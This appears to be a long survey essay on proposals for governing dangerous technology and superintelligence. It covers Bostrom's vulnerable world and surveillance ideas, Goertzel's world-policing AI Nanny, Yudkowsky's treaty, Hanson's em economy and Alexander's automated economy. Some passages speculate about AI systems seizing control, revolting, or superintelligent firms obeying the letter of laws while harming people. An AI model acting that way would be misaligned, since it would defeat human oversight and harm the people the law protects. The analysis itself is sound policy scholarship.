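The hidden danger is less far-fetched than the example suggests. Before the first nuclear test, Manhattan Project scientists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954 their successors calculated that a new bomb would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom argued that the scientists could have made a mistake like this in the earlier calculation about the atmosphere.

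AI is a minor topic in the paper. In a note, Bostrom suggested that a race to build superintelligence could be a real example of powerful actors facing bad incentives. The leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it was safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

### Why milder remedies fall short

In principle, there are four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technology, change what people want, police them far more effectively, or govern the world as a whole. Bostrom thought the first two could provide only partial protection.

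Stopping all invention is hardly realistic, and permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Bostrom supported a more selective policy, which he called *differential technological development*, of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. A physicist could decline to work on enriching uranium with lasers, for example, and a funder could pay for better monitoring of disease outbreaks. But if attack remains easier than defence, this policy only delays the danger.

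Bostrom estimated that even if changing what people want halved the apocalyptic residual, the risk from easy weapons of mass destruction might fall by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed to ruin civilisation is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of attackers helps only if it brings them below the number needed. Since a halving is about 0.3 orders of magnitude, it would make the difference in 10 per cent of cases if the uncertainty covered three orders of magnitude, and in 5 per cent if it covered six.

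More altruism would do little to prevent small harms that add up, either. Suppose half the world's population would do something collectively ruinous if it saved each of them 1 per cent of their income. If people became twice as altruistic, they would do it only if it saved them at least 2 per cent. The added altruism would therefore save civilisation only if the actual saving fell between 1 and 2 per cent.

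This leaves policing and global governance, and the policing would have to be almost perfect. The following figures are illustrative and not Bostrom's. Suppose a million people could cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying each year. The chance that at least one of them tries is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent a year. If the police block 99 per cent of attempts, the chance of a catastrophe falls to about 1 per cent a year, but over a century it is still about 63 per cent.

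| Attempts blocked | Chance of catastrophe in a year | Chance over a century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | Almost certain |
| 90% | 9.5% | Almost certain |
| 99% | 1% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 1% |

The illustration assumes that every attempt the police miss succeeds, and that nobody invents a defence in a hundred years. With a good vaccine or a shorter period of danger, much less policing would be enough. But we can see from the figures why Bostrom was not satisfied with deterrence, which has little effect on people who are willing to die.

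### The freedom tag

To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon". In it, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag sends encrypted sound and video to computers that classify what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the video goes to an officer at a "patriot monitoring station", who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces, and other machines and people monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom gave the tag an Orwellian name to remind readers of other ways a government might use it.

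He calculated that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output. He assumed the $140 figure rather than estimating it from the cost of components and wages. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, it comes to about $1.1 trillion a year, which is slightly more than 1 per cent of world output at market exchange rates and less than 1 per cent after adjusting for prices in each country. He thought the system could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. A cheaper version would put tags only on people already on a list of suspects.

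If a single person could release a disease that could kill billions, surveillance in one country would not be enough. Bostrom argued that a state which refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would then resemble a failed state that shelters pirates, however well run it was otherwise, and other states would have grounds for complaint. He therefore asked what could compel such a state to comply, and what could make great powers give up weapons that rewarded a first strike. A global institution might order the great powers to dismantle these weapons and send inspectors to check, or it might keep its own arsenal in case someone cheated. For the purposes of his hypothesis, a single dominant superpower would serve equally well.

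### What Bostrom endorsed

Bostrom endorsed a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that counts in their favour but that other reasons may outweigh. He thought its strength was roughly proportional to the probability that the world is vulnerable. He gave no verdict on whether these powers would be desirable overall, and acknowledged that they could help despots or leave the world with a bad government it could never replace. Critics have nonetheless often read the freedom tag as a proposal.

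He recommended much more modest measures for the near future. They include background checks and monitoring for scientists in some biology laboratories, better tracking of key materials, and having a few closely monitored companies supply DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it.

The 2019 paper is still not quite neutral. Bostrom described the benefits of surveillance at length and said almost nothing about the drawbacks, reasoning that people already know them. He also wrote that a net increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting in return for protection against easy mass destruction. But the paper is more careful than his 2002 paper, in which he made his boldest prescriptions and told states that they would have a duty to use force.

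### Hanson's reply

Hanson (2018) answered a prepublication version of Bostrom's paper in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He called himself a big fan of Bostrom but noticed that Bostrom kept finding future problems that more governance could solve. Hanson argued that researchers have written a vast amount about what goes wrong when governments have more power and when they have less, so anyone extending that work into the distant future should look for new dangers on both sides.

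Hanson also questioned whether small groups can do ever more damage with guns, germs, computers and so on. Many people in the technology industry were saying so, though Bostrom had not claimed that the world is becoming more vulnerable, and Hanson had yet to see a data series showing such a trend. He quoted the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's in Oxford, who had found no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do. Sandberg had looked at an index of weapon lethality, which rises very steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons are about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons require large support teams.

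Hanson worried more broadly that "bad cases make bad law". Lawyers warn against rewriting a law to suit an extreme case, and he thought the same might apply to planning the future around unlikely catastrophes. Some imaginable extreme scenarios call for more governance and others for less, and it is very hard to weigh them against each other. He suggested improving the quality of governance first, so that people could have more of its benefits without the drawbacks.

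The lack of a trend is a good answer to people who say there is one, but it does little to weaken the urn argument, because a black ball would be a sudden break from the past. A chart of explosives up to 1944 would have given little warning of a bomb more than a thousand times as powerful as any before it.

The best reply to Hanson is the passage on timing in Bostrom's paper. Waiting for clear evidence is sensible only if the world can act after the evidence arrives, and Bostrom doubted that it could. The superpowers feared nuclear war for decades and spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. Negotiators need time to explain an agreement and settle its terms, and one government may change its mind while others are still being persuaded. A surveillance system would take years to build, but a blogger might explain how to turn last week's biology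 paper into a weapon, leaving only days or hours to respond. Bostrom therefore considered building the system early and keeping most of it switched off unless several independent parties consented to its use.

He admitted in a note that governments had dealt successfully with ozone depletion, so international cooperation is not always too slow. The timing argument also does not answer Hanson's point about extreme cases. A surveillance system is dangerous even on standby, and a government that builds one early accepts that danger in exchange for protection against a weapon that may never exist. The two disagreed mostly about how likely such a weapon is, and neither had a good way to find out.

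In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, thought it odd to treat invention as random draws from the urn, since every new technology depends on others that people can study. He proposed that researchers map these dependencies, as computer games do with their "tech trees", and identify the dangerous branches before anyone reached them. This would meet some of Hanson's demand for evidence, but the map would also be useful to an attacker. Bostrom had already warned that assessing risks can spread dangerous information.

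Ćirković also suggested that oppression creates people who want to destroy civilisation. He named the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence, but the possibility matters because policing that blocks more attacks could also create more attackers. In the illustration above, a system that blocks 99 per cent of attempts but makes ten times as many people want to attack lets through as many attacks as one that blocks 90 per cent and provokes nobody.

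### A caretaker machine

Goertzel had criticised the Extropians for wanting to abolish government. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011), he proposed an AI that would police the planet while people worked out how to create a good Singularity. By the Singularity he meant the point at which AI far beyond human intelligence transforms the world. He thought Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would require astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science, while an AI Nanny would be only a very difficult engineering project, perhaps possible in a couple of decades.

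The Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and control a huge force of robots, with connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the systems that run buildings. Its builders would give it goals such as these:

- abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful goods;
- prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to do its job;
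- avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance;
- listen to thoughtful people who believe it has misunderstood its goals;
- avoid changing those goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence;
- hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel based his argument on the beliefs that nobody could halt technological progress, that it would let people do more and more damage with less and less skill and money, and that humans would become steadily worse at monitoring it. Hanson later asked to see data for the second claim. Goertzel also thought an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely bring about the Singularity. The Nanny would have a limited term because he considered permanent restrictions on technology undesirable.

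The 200-year term is less reassuring than it sounds, and Goertzel himself called the figure arbitrary. If people still had no safe design when it ended, they could restart the Nanny for another 200 years or so. If they found one after 20 years, they would have to wait the remaining 180. When the term ended, power would pass to another machine, not back to a human government. In the abstract of a journal version, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), he also allowed for a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

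He answered a long list of objections with varying success. To the objection that the Nanny might become a tyrant, he replied, as Yudkowsky had, that the corrupting effect of power is a fact about human psychology. To the objection that somebody might notice a fatal flaw just after the machine had taken control, his whole answer was "Oops." He thought the builders would have good reason not to secretly program it to obey them, since rivals who suspected a secret password might torture them for it. That is a poor safeguard, because rivals could suspect honest builders too. His other suggestion, an open and democratic international project, is better.

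Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute raised a more technical objection. According to *Nanny AI*, an online encyclopaedia entry, they thought making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. This seems right. Limiting the machine's intelligence avoids the problem of keeping its goals stable while it redesigns itself, but its builders would still have to specify those goals correctly and make sure it gave up power on time.

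Goertzel thought the Nanny was an unpleasant necessity, like government. He wrote that he hated bosses and bureaucracies, but that armed gangs would probably take over without governments. His later work favored decentralization. In 2017 he helped found SingularityNET, a marketplace where AI programs can trade services without a central owner, and he has argued that no single company or government should control advanced AI. A network like that seems unlikely to be able to police the planet.

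### A world state that might not be strong enough

Goertzel accepted that installing a Nanny would require a world government, "sort of". Either one party would impose the machine on everyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they ever had. He pointed to the work of his friend and fellow AI researcher Hugo de Garis for the second possibility.

De Garis (2011) based his case for a world state, which he called Globa, on the growth of the internet. If its speed doubled every year, it would be about a trillion times faster after 40 years. Everyone could then watch lifelike broadcasts from everywhere, and most broadcasters would use English to reach the largest audience. People would compare customs and adopt the best, and poor people with access to free lessons would rise into the middle class and demand a vote. He argued that since democracies do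 not fight one another, the world could stop spending over a trillion dollars a year on arms. Regional blocs like the European Union would keep merging until only one was left, with a global president, parliament, police force and currency.

Nearly every step in de Garis's argument is doubtful. For example, he assumed that two countries would keep becoming democratic each year, but that trend has not continued. But he wanted a world state to bring peace and end poverty, so he had no need to exaggerate what it could do about AI, and he was pessimistic on that point. He expected humanity to split into "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who would kill to stop them. A third group, the "Cyborgists", would want to become such machines themselves. The Terrans would have to strike while they were still cleverer than their enemies, and de Garis thought the war could kill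 billions.

Globa, a world state, would end wars between countries. But de Garis feared a civil war over whether humanity should remain the dominant species, and he doubted that Globa would survive it. In Bostrom's terms, Globa would solve the problem of coordinating states and still fail, because its citizens would disagree about the outcome it was supposed to protect. Bostrom's preventive policing is meant for acts that almost everyone opposes, but by de Garis's account, people polled were about evenly divided on whether to build the machines.

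### Yudkowsky's treaty

Yudkowsky used to place his hopes in a small, well-prepared team, but by 2023 he was calling for a worldwide ban on developing more powerful AI. That year he wrote in TIME that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued for a ban at greater length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

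In April, he explained the reasoning in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026). If a product endangers only customers who understand the risk, he would normally leave the decision to them and the company. If it harms the neighbours, as cigarette smoke does, different cities and countries can try different laws. But a superintelligence built in one country could kill people anywhere, so he argues that the rules have to be international. When supporters of an American ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, he told them that a machine in another country would be just as deadly. They later added to their proposal a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules.

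Under his proposal, governments would collect the expensive specialised chips used for large AI systems in a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. This would be much less intrusive than the freedom tag, because inspectors would mostly watch buildings and machines. It would work only while dangerous AI needs equipment that is rare and easy to detect. Bostrom had made the same point about materials in general, noting that nobody could control a weapon made of glass and batteries by restricting the ingredients.

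MIRI's own draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), therefore covers research as well as chips. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. People could keep using today's safe applications, and the restrictions would last until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe. Verification is central to the plan because the two leading countries do not trust each other. But checking what researchers are working on is much harder than counting chips, and would bring the treaty closer to policing individuals.

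Yudkowsky had dismissed plans that need unanimous cooperation, but he could support a universal ban because a coalition of great powers would enforce the treaty on countries that did not agree to it. He imagined North Korea, with about 50 nuclear weapons, stealing chips and building a secret data centre. He argued that the other powers should say plainly that they are terrified and will destroy the building with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He did not expect nuclear retaliation, but he thought the threat of it should not stop them. He wanted the warning to be blunt because he believed that vague diplomatic language had misled Hitler about Poland in 1939 and Saddam Hussein about Kuwait in 1990.

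Yudkowsky's proposal closely resembles what Bostrom recommended for nanotechnology in 2002, including trying persuasion before force and being willing to attack a country that had attacked nobody. Yudkowsky distinguished such force more carefully from private violence. He argued that law makes force predictable, so people can avoid it by obeying. He also argued that stopping 5 per cent of AI research would not save a proportionate share of humanity, and that an individual's attack on one company would achieve nothing because its competitors would buy the chips and hire the researchers.

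His precedent is the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, on which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated despite their hostility. It shows that enemies can cooperate when both are frightened enough, but nine states now have nuclear weapons. If one unsupervised project could kill everyone, as Yudkowsky believes, an AI treaty with a similar record would fail.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

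Scher and colleagues acknowledged in November 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not yet exist. A year later governments were much more willing to discuss losing control of AI, but they had agreed to very little.

Britain made the most ambitious proposal. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must unite behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). His reason, which Yudkowsky would recognise, was that AI able to improve itself "has come a lot closer in recent months", as CNA reported in *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026). Britain hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" that would call for human intervention, incident reporting and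 independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The government intends to seek international agreement before introducing an AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The compact would ask developers to keep their systems under control and report failures, while MIRI's treaty would stop them from building more capable systems at all. A country could comply with every item on the British list and still race to build superintelligence.

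In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China, in its account, called for AI to remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no mention of this in the written statements. Neither government announced limits on training or inspections of data centres, the core of MIRI's draft.

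Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argued that Britain's plan needs the support of the same two countries. In *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), the Greek news site Enikos, drawing on a Politico report, described American reservations, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Bostrom had warned in 2019 that agreements of this kind can take decades even when everyone accepts the danger.

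## The case for competing minds under markets and law

Both a treaty against superintelligence and a singleton need an authority that can overrule holdouts. Some early writers saw such an authority as the greater danger. They thought people would be safer among many competing powers that traded under common rules, with nobody in overall charge. The Extropians argued this about human society, two computer scientists applied it to software, and Hanson applied it to a future economy in which humans are a small minority.

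### Extropian politics

In *The Extropian Principles*, Max More (1996) listed "spontaneous order" among the five principles that Extropians shared. He meant order that nobody designs, as in an ecosystem or a market. Knowledge of what people want and what things cost is scattered across society, and he thought prices capture more of it than any group of experts could collect. He therefore expected planners to decide badly even if they meant well, and to suppress the experiments from which everybody learns. He wrote that people were evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" and towards power spread among independent agents who coordinate by trading. He included democracy because he rejected all coercion, even for the good of the majority.

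Extropians disagreed about how much government this would leave. Tom W. Bell, who had founded their magazine with More under the name T. O. Morrow, argued for none and wanted legal systems to compete for customers. In *Privately Produced Law*, Bell (1991) argued that a government could hire contractors for defence, police and money and still be a state as long as it controlled the law. He therefore thought the usual debate between supporters of a minimal state and supporters of no state, over whether private firms could provide these services, missed the point.

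One of Bell's examples was Anglo-Saxon England, where groups of ten or twelve neighbours guaranteed one another's good behaviour and paid the fines of any member found guilty. This gave them a reason to watch each other and expel persistent offenders. Someone with no group to vouch for them could hardly do business away from their own land. The law recognised only crimes against individuals, so offenders normally compensated the victim or the victim's family. Bell saw a modern equivalent in commercial arbitration. The largest American arbitration association took 52,520 cases in 1989, over 36 per cent more than in 1980. He attributed the growth to the greater speed and efficiency of private courts.

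Bell thought others had answered the objection that private judges depend on state courts to back up their decisions. In his own history, though, customary law lost to kings, who could subsidise their courts out of taxes and use far more force than rivals who relied on trust. This is a harder problem. In Bell's telling, Henry II had Archbishop Becket killed when they quarrelled over the limits of church courts. Expulsion is a severe punishment for people who need their neighbours' business, but it does little to anyone strong enough to take what they want.

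More later softened his own position. In July 1996 he told the mailing list, in a message headed *Re: The Extropian Principles*, that he meant to drop "spontaneous order" from the principles because most people did not understand the term and it might suggest that Extropians liked every spontaneous order and its results. The section on its replacement, "open society", in More's 1998 version of *The Extropian Principles* favours the rule of law, opposes "dangerous concentrations of coercive power" and commits Extropians to no particular economic structure.

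The word "coercive" does not cover dominance gained through market success. Goertzel had complained to the list in 1996 that free markets tend toward monopoly, citing Microsoft. More replied that this kind of dominance simply meant great success in the market, and he did not agree that it harmed everyone.

### Programs that trade

Mark Miller, a computer scientist at Xerox, and Eric Drexler, better known for his work on nanotechnology, had already proposed running computers as markets. They called such a system *agoric*, after the Greek word for a marketplace. In *Markets and Computation* (1988), they proposed that owners of storage space and processor time charge programs for using them. Each program would pass its costs on to whoever used it, and could add a royalty for its author. Prices would rise when a machine was busy, which would discourage trivial uses, and fall to near zero when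 it was idle, which would attract work.

The essential rule is *encapsulation*: no program can read or alter the contents of another unless the other allows it. Programmers had adopted this rule to stop the parts of a large system from interfering with each other, and Miller and Drexler remarked that these programmers had reinvented property rights. Human law can only punish a thief afterwards, whereas a computer can make theft impossible. Miller and Drexler wrote in an accompanying paper, *Comparative Ecology* (1988), that programs in such a market could no more steal than people could travel faster than light.

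They also wanted to explain why selfish programs would cooperate. They started with a tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which computer programs repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player always scores more in a single round by cheating, but the players meet again. A program called Tit for Tat won the tournament by cooperating first and then copying its opponent's last move.

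Miller and Drexler simulated a population of Tit for Tat players, "suckers" who always cooperate and "con men" who always cheat. The payoffs imply these scores over a game of 200 rounds:

| Player | Against Tit for Tat | Against a con man | Against a sucker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 600 | 199 | 600 |
| Con man | 204 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Sucker | 600 | 0 | 600 |

In the simulation, con men multiplied while there were suckers to exploit, then ran out of victims and died out, because Tit for Tat players score 600 with each other and con men score only 200. Once the suckers have gone, a few Tit for Tat players who can find each other are enough to take over a population of con men. If they make up a fraction *p* of the population, they come out ahead when 600*p* + 199(1 − *p*) is more than 204*p* + 200(1 − *p*), which requires *p* to be above 1/397, or about a quarter of 1 per cent.

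Miller and Drexler thought that a market of this kind might speed up progress in AI. People would write small programs that sold their specialist knowledge as a service, and the whole system could become intelligent, just as the computer industry can do things no individual could. The system would typically have no goals of its own, only the many different goals of its participants. With Yudkowsky's seed AI, by contrast, everything depends on giving one machine the right goals.

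The proposal has two weak points. First, whoever controls the hardware can break rules that the programs cannot. Miller and Drexler suggested sealed boxes that would erase their secret keys if anyone tampered with them. That would protect software from thieves, but it leaves open who would make the boxes. Second, Tit for Tat deters cheating only if the cheated player can retaliate in the next round, so it would not deter a player who could destroy the other in one move.

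### The em economy

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) considered what would happen if the new participants in the market were copies of people. He assumed that designing intelligence from scratch would be extremely hard, so engineers would learn to copy brains before they understood them. He still thought so decades later, when he said on The Jim Rutt Show that human-level AI was two to four centuries away. He had asked researchers how far their part of the field had come in 20 years, and they typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way.

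That forecast now looks wrong. AI software has advanced much faster than brain emulation, and nobody has emulated a human brain. But most of Hanson's economics requires only that capable workers be cheap to copy, and he wrote in 1994 that the same financial preparations would make sense if AI came first.

His example was an em who works as a contract lawyer. Suppose that human lawyers earn $100,000 a year and that an em costs $10,000 a year to run. (These figures are not Hanson's.) A lender offers to pay for a copy of the em, and she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. If she thinks a life on $12,000 a year is worth living, she will keep agreeing until competition among her copies has pushed the wage down to about $12,000. The wage will fall even if nearly every other em lawyer would refuse to work for less than $50,000. Those lawyers will lose their jobs, and copies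 of her will do much of the world's contract law.

Wages would therefore depend on the most willing capable worker, rather than on the ordinary one as they do today. Lenders would speed this up by looking for people who value life even when it is hard, since their copies would be the most likely to repay. Hanson expected ems to give up whatever did not make them more productive in the long run. He did not expect them to become as poor as possible, because an em too poor to work well would earn less for its lineage. In the interview he suggested that most ems would be copies of the few hundred most productive humans.

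The economy would also grow very fast, because factories could produce new workers as quickly as new machines. Output now doubles about every 15 years. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson used one month as his working estimate of the em economy's doubling time. He based this partly on a 3D printer that could print about half of its own parts in three days. If the remaining parts took ten times as long, the printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. He also noted that economies had grown much faster under farming than under foraging, and much faster again under industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month.

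Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist in the same department as Hanson, found these arguments "astoundingly weak". He wrote on Econlib in 2016 that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow such growth, from zoning laws to shortages of raw materials, and that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. In a shorter post there a few days later, he said the economy would never double in a year, never mind a month. Yudkowsky replied in the comments, asking what bottleneck could persist despite any amount of technological progress. Both have a point. It is hard to name a physical limit that would rule out doubling in a year, but a 3D printer is poor evidence about how quickly a whole economy can copy its mines, power stations and courts.

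### Living on capital

Human wages would fall along with em wages, so humans would have to live on what they already owned. Hanson thought nearly everyone could still become richer, because total wealth would rise and people who owned shares in the firms that lend to ems would receive part of what the ems earned.

An economy that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold (2^12) in a year. At today's rate, the same growth would take 180 years. Suppose total wealth grows as fast as output, prices are stable, and a household starts with $100,000.

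| What the household does | Its wealth after a year | Its share of all wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Owns a slice of the whole economy and reinvests everything | $410 million | Unchanged |
| Owns the same slice, but spends or pays in tax 5 per cent a month | $221 million | 54 per cent |
| Owns assets that double every two months | $6.4 million | 1.6 per cent |
| Keeps cash | $100,000 | 0.02 per cent |

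The household keeps pace with the economy only if it keeps its share of the capital. It can live well without keeping pace, since $6.4 million is plenty if bread still costs the same. But anything in fixed supply, such as land near an em city, would probably rise in price with total wealth, and a household that fell behind would have less and less influence over companies and governments. A family that needed three months to sell its house and buy shares would miss three doublings and end up with an eighth as much as one that invested immediately.

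People who own nothing are in the most danger, because their share of the capital stays at zero and they can no longer earn a wage.

### What Hanson recommended

In his 1994 essay, Hanson advised readers to diversify their assets, to save more if they could not diversify, and to look for ways to trade part of their future wages for other kinds of wealth. He wanted financial institutions to make such trades possible and lenders to be free to protect themselves, for example by refusing to lend to any em if another copy of the same person had deliberately defaulted.

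Hanson wanted governments to allow ems and copying. He argued that a ban in one country would only delay the change until another country developed the technology, and might make the outcome less equal. Computers would keep improving during the delay, so the first ems would be faster and cheaper to copy, and billions of copies of a few dozen people might fill nearly every job. For the same reason, he favoured speeding up the research. If voters insisted on intervention, he thought politicians should tax ems and copies and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. He noted that if each copy counted as a person, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. He also doubted that political systems would manage it, because they had often failed to find such bargains before.

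Hanson's remaining advice was about keeping peace between humans and ems. He observed that neighbouring nations go to war and slaves rebel, but short people do not rise up and kill tall people, because the two groups live and work together. He therefore argued that humans should let ems live among them, trade with them and borrow from the same banks. He thought it would be especially unwise to treat ems as property. In a footnote, he extended the argument to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

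Hanson returned to this in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), after a workshop where two dozen experts had mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He asked readers to imagine having to emigrate. Few people would choose a country by comparing its inhabitants' values. They would want people they knew, affordable goods, useful work and protection from theft and violence. By the same reasoning, a country should welcome immigrants who are capable and obey the law, and need not care much what else they want.

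Hanson applied this to two periods. While robots are roughly as capable as humans, people should want them to be as able as possible, because people gain more from trading with able partners. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans will be like people choosing where to retire. They will have few skills to sell, so they will need robots that respect their property. If the robots use the same law among themselves, he thought humans could have "a long and prosperous future" on a modest share of an enormous economy.

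Hanson allowed that values matter in some cases, such as when robots can vote to change the law or are unhappy enough to revolt. But in general he preferred rules that let creatures with different goals live together. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, part of an exchange with the philosopher David Chalmers, he compared this with the ideal of AI systems that provably have benign values and will pass them on to every system they build. He thought that even attempting such proofs would require very strict control over every later generation, and that it would be easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones, under enforceable contracts, to preserve particular loyalties.

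A reply on the forum LessWrong, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, pointed out that trading with the world economy makes people better off, but that they would gain far more if the economy were devoted above all else to pleasing them. This explains why Yudkowsky aimed so high. Hanson would presumably answer that people should not risk everything for the best outcome when an acceptable one is easier to get. The choice depends on whether law would protect humans.

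### Where the humans went

Caplan's main complaint about *The Age of Em* was that it says so little about biological humans. If Hanson were neutral about whether ems are people, Caplan argued, he would have given each group about half the book. Caplan put the humans' actual share at about 2 per cent. Hanson told readers that the book was about their descendants, meaning ems, but Caplan thought almost everyone else would take the word to mean their biological descendants.

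Caplan also thought Hanson had made a pleasant future sound horrible. Hanson described humans as marginalised because they would be few and would live far from the em cities. Caplan argued that nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginalised if they owned 90 per cent of the modern world's assets. Humans would be rich investors in Hanson's own account, and Caplan thought ems would "dominate" them no more than employees dominate shareholders.

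In the comments, Hanson answered a reader who expected humans to control the ems by asking how much control stockholders have over public companies today. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks ownership guarantees obedience, but it also makes his own scenario more worrying, because the retired humans would depend entirely on their stock.

Caplan expected ems to be much duller than Hanson did, because employers who could copy anyone would choose humble workaholics with little personal life. He therefore found it silly to discuss ems' love affairs and religion. He also thought employers might threaten ems with pain. Hanson had argued that pain must be a poor motivator in advanced jobs because modern employers so rarely use it. Caplan replied that employers avoid it because free workers would quit, and that fear did motivate Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit.

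Hanson partly answered this. He told another reader that nobody knows of a part of the brain responsible for self-awareness that engineers could remove without breaking the rest. In 1994 he had also expected copies of one person to try hard to differ from each other. But Caplan's prediction depends only on careful selection, not surgery, and Hanson's own argument about lenders and wages supports it.

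Caplan found the docility reassuring because he thought docile ems would never threaten their creators. But this seems to overlook that a docile worker obeys whoever gives the orders, and that in Hanson's economy most managers would be ems.

### An economy without people

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, kept Hanson's assumption of fast growth without a sudden takeoff but dropped the human-like ems. He imagined an electric-car battery company that replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a program that runs the business. Each decision raises profits. Then an automated fund buys the company, and its customers become other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could build mines, railways and spaceships forever without doing anyone any good.

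Alexander acknowledged the obvious objection that somebody has to want the products. One firm could make mining robots out of steel while another used those robots to mine steel, and in theory the two could keep each other going indefinitely, but people would have no reason to finance them. Companies exist to sell to humans, or to other companies that do, and tracing their ownership back far enough should lead to human shareholders. He concluded that the economy could stop serving humans only by accident, perhaps because each of a hundred layers of companies slightly misread what the next one wanted.

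His more serious worry was about regulation. Companies today look for loopholes in laws that cost them money, and companies run by superintelligent programs would be much better at finding them. Getting them to behave well would mean giving them good values, which is the problem of Friendly AI again. If so, law cannot replace good values, because a sufficiently clever program can obey the letter of any law and still ruin the people the law was supposed to protect.

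Hanson's em economy at least avoids the pointlessness. When a reader asked what the ems would produce and for whom, he replied that a subsistence economy mostly makes what its members need to survive, which for ems includes computers, energy and cooling. The customers would be the ems themselves. This would not reassure someone who doubts that ems are conscious, as Caplan does, and it does not apply to companies run by other kinds of AI. Alexander did not expect any of this, because he thought a superintelligence would probably emerge in a laboratory first. In the most hopeful version he could think of, the automated companies might agree on a rule of law to protect economic growth, and this might involve leaving humans alive. Hanson had a similar hope, but Alexander was much less confident in it.

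### Politics in disguise?

The interviewer Nikola Danaylov read a draft of the book three years before it came out and had a heated argument with Hanson about it. Danaylov (2013), in *Robin Hanson (part 2)*, called some of its suggestions "an extremist politics in disguise". He objected to passages about private firms taking over law, policing and punishment, giving ems that run 1,000 times faster 1,000 times as many votes, and deleting ems that cannot pay for their storage. He compared the deletions to shooting people who fall behind with the rent. He argued that no social science could justify such policies, because whether to adopt them is an ethical and political question.

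He is right that economics cannot justify them, but Hanson can forecast them without justifying them. In the published book, Hanson wrote that he was assuming social systems would mostly fail to prevent outcomes that many people find lamentable, so he does not seem to be promoting those outcomes. He openly stated his recommendations in 1994, including a redistributive tax as a second-best policy. Caplan disliked the book, although he shares much of Hanson's politics.

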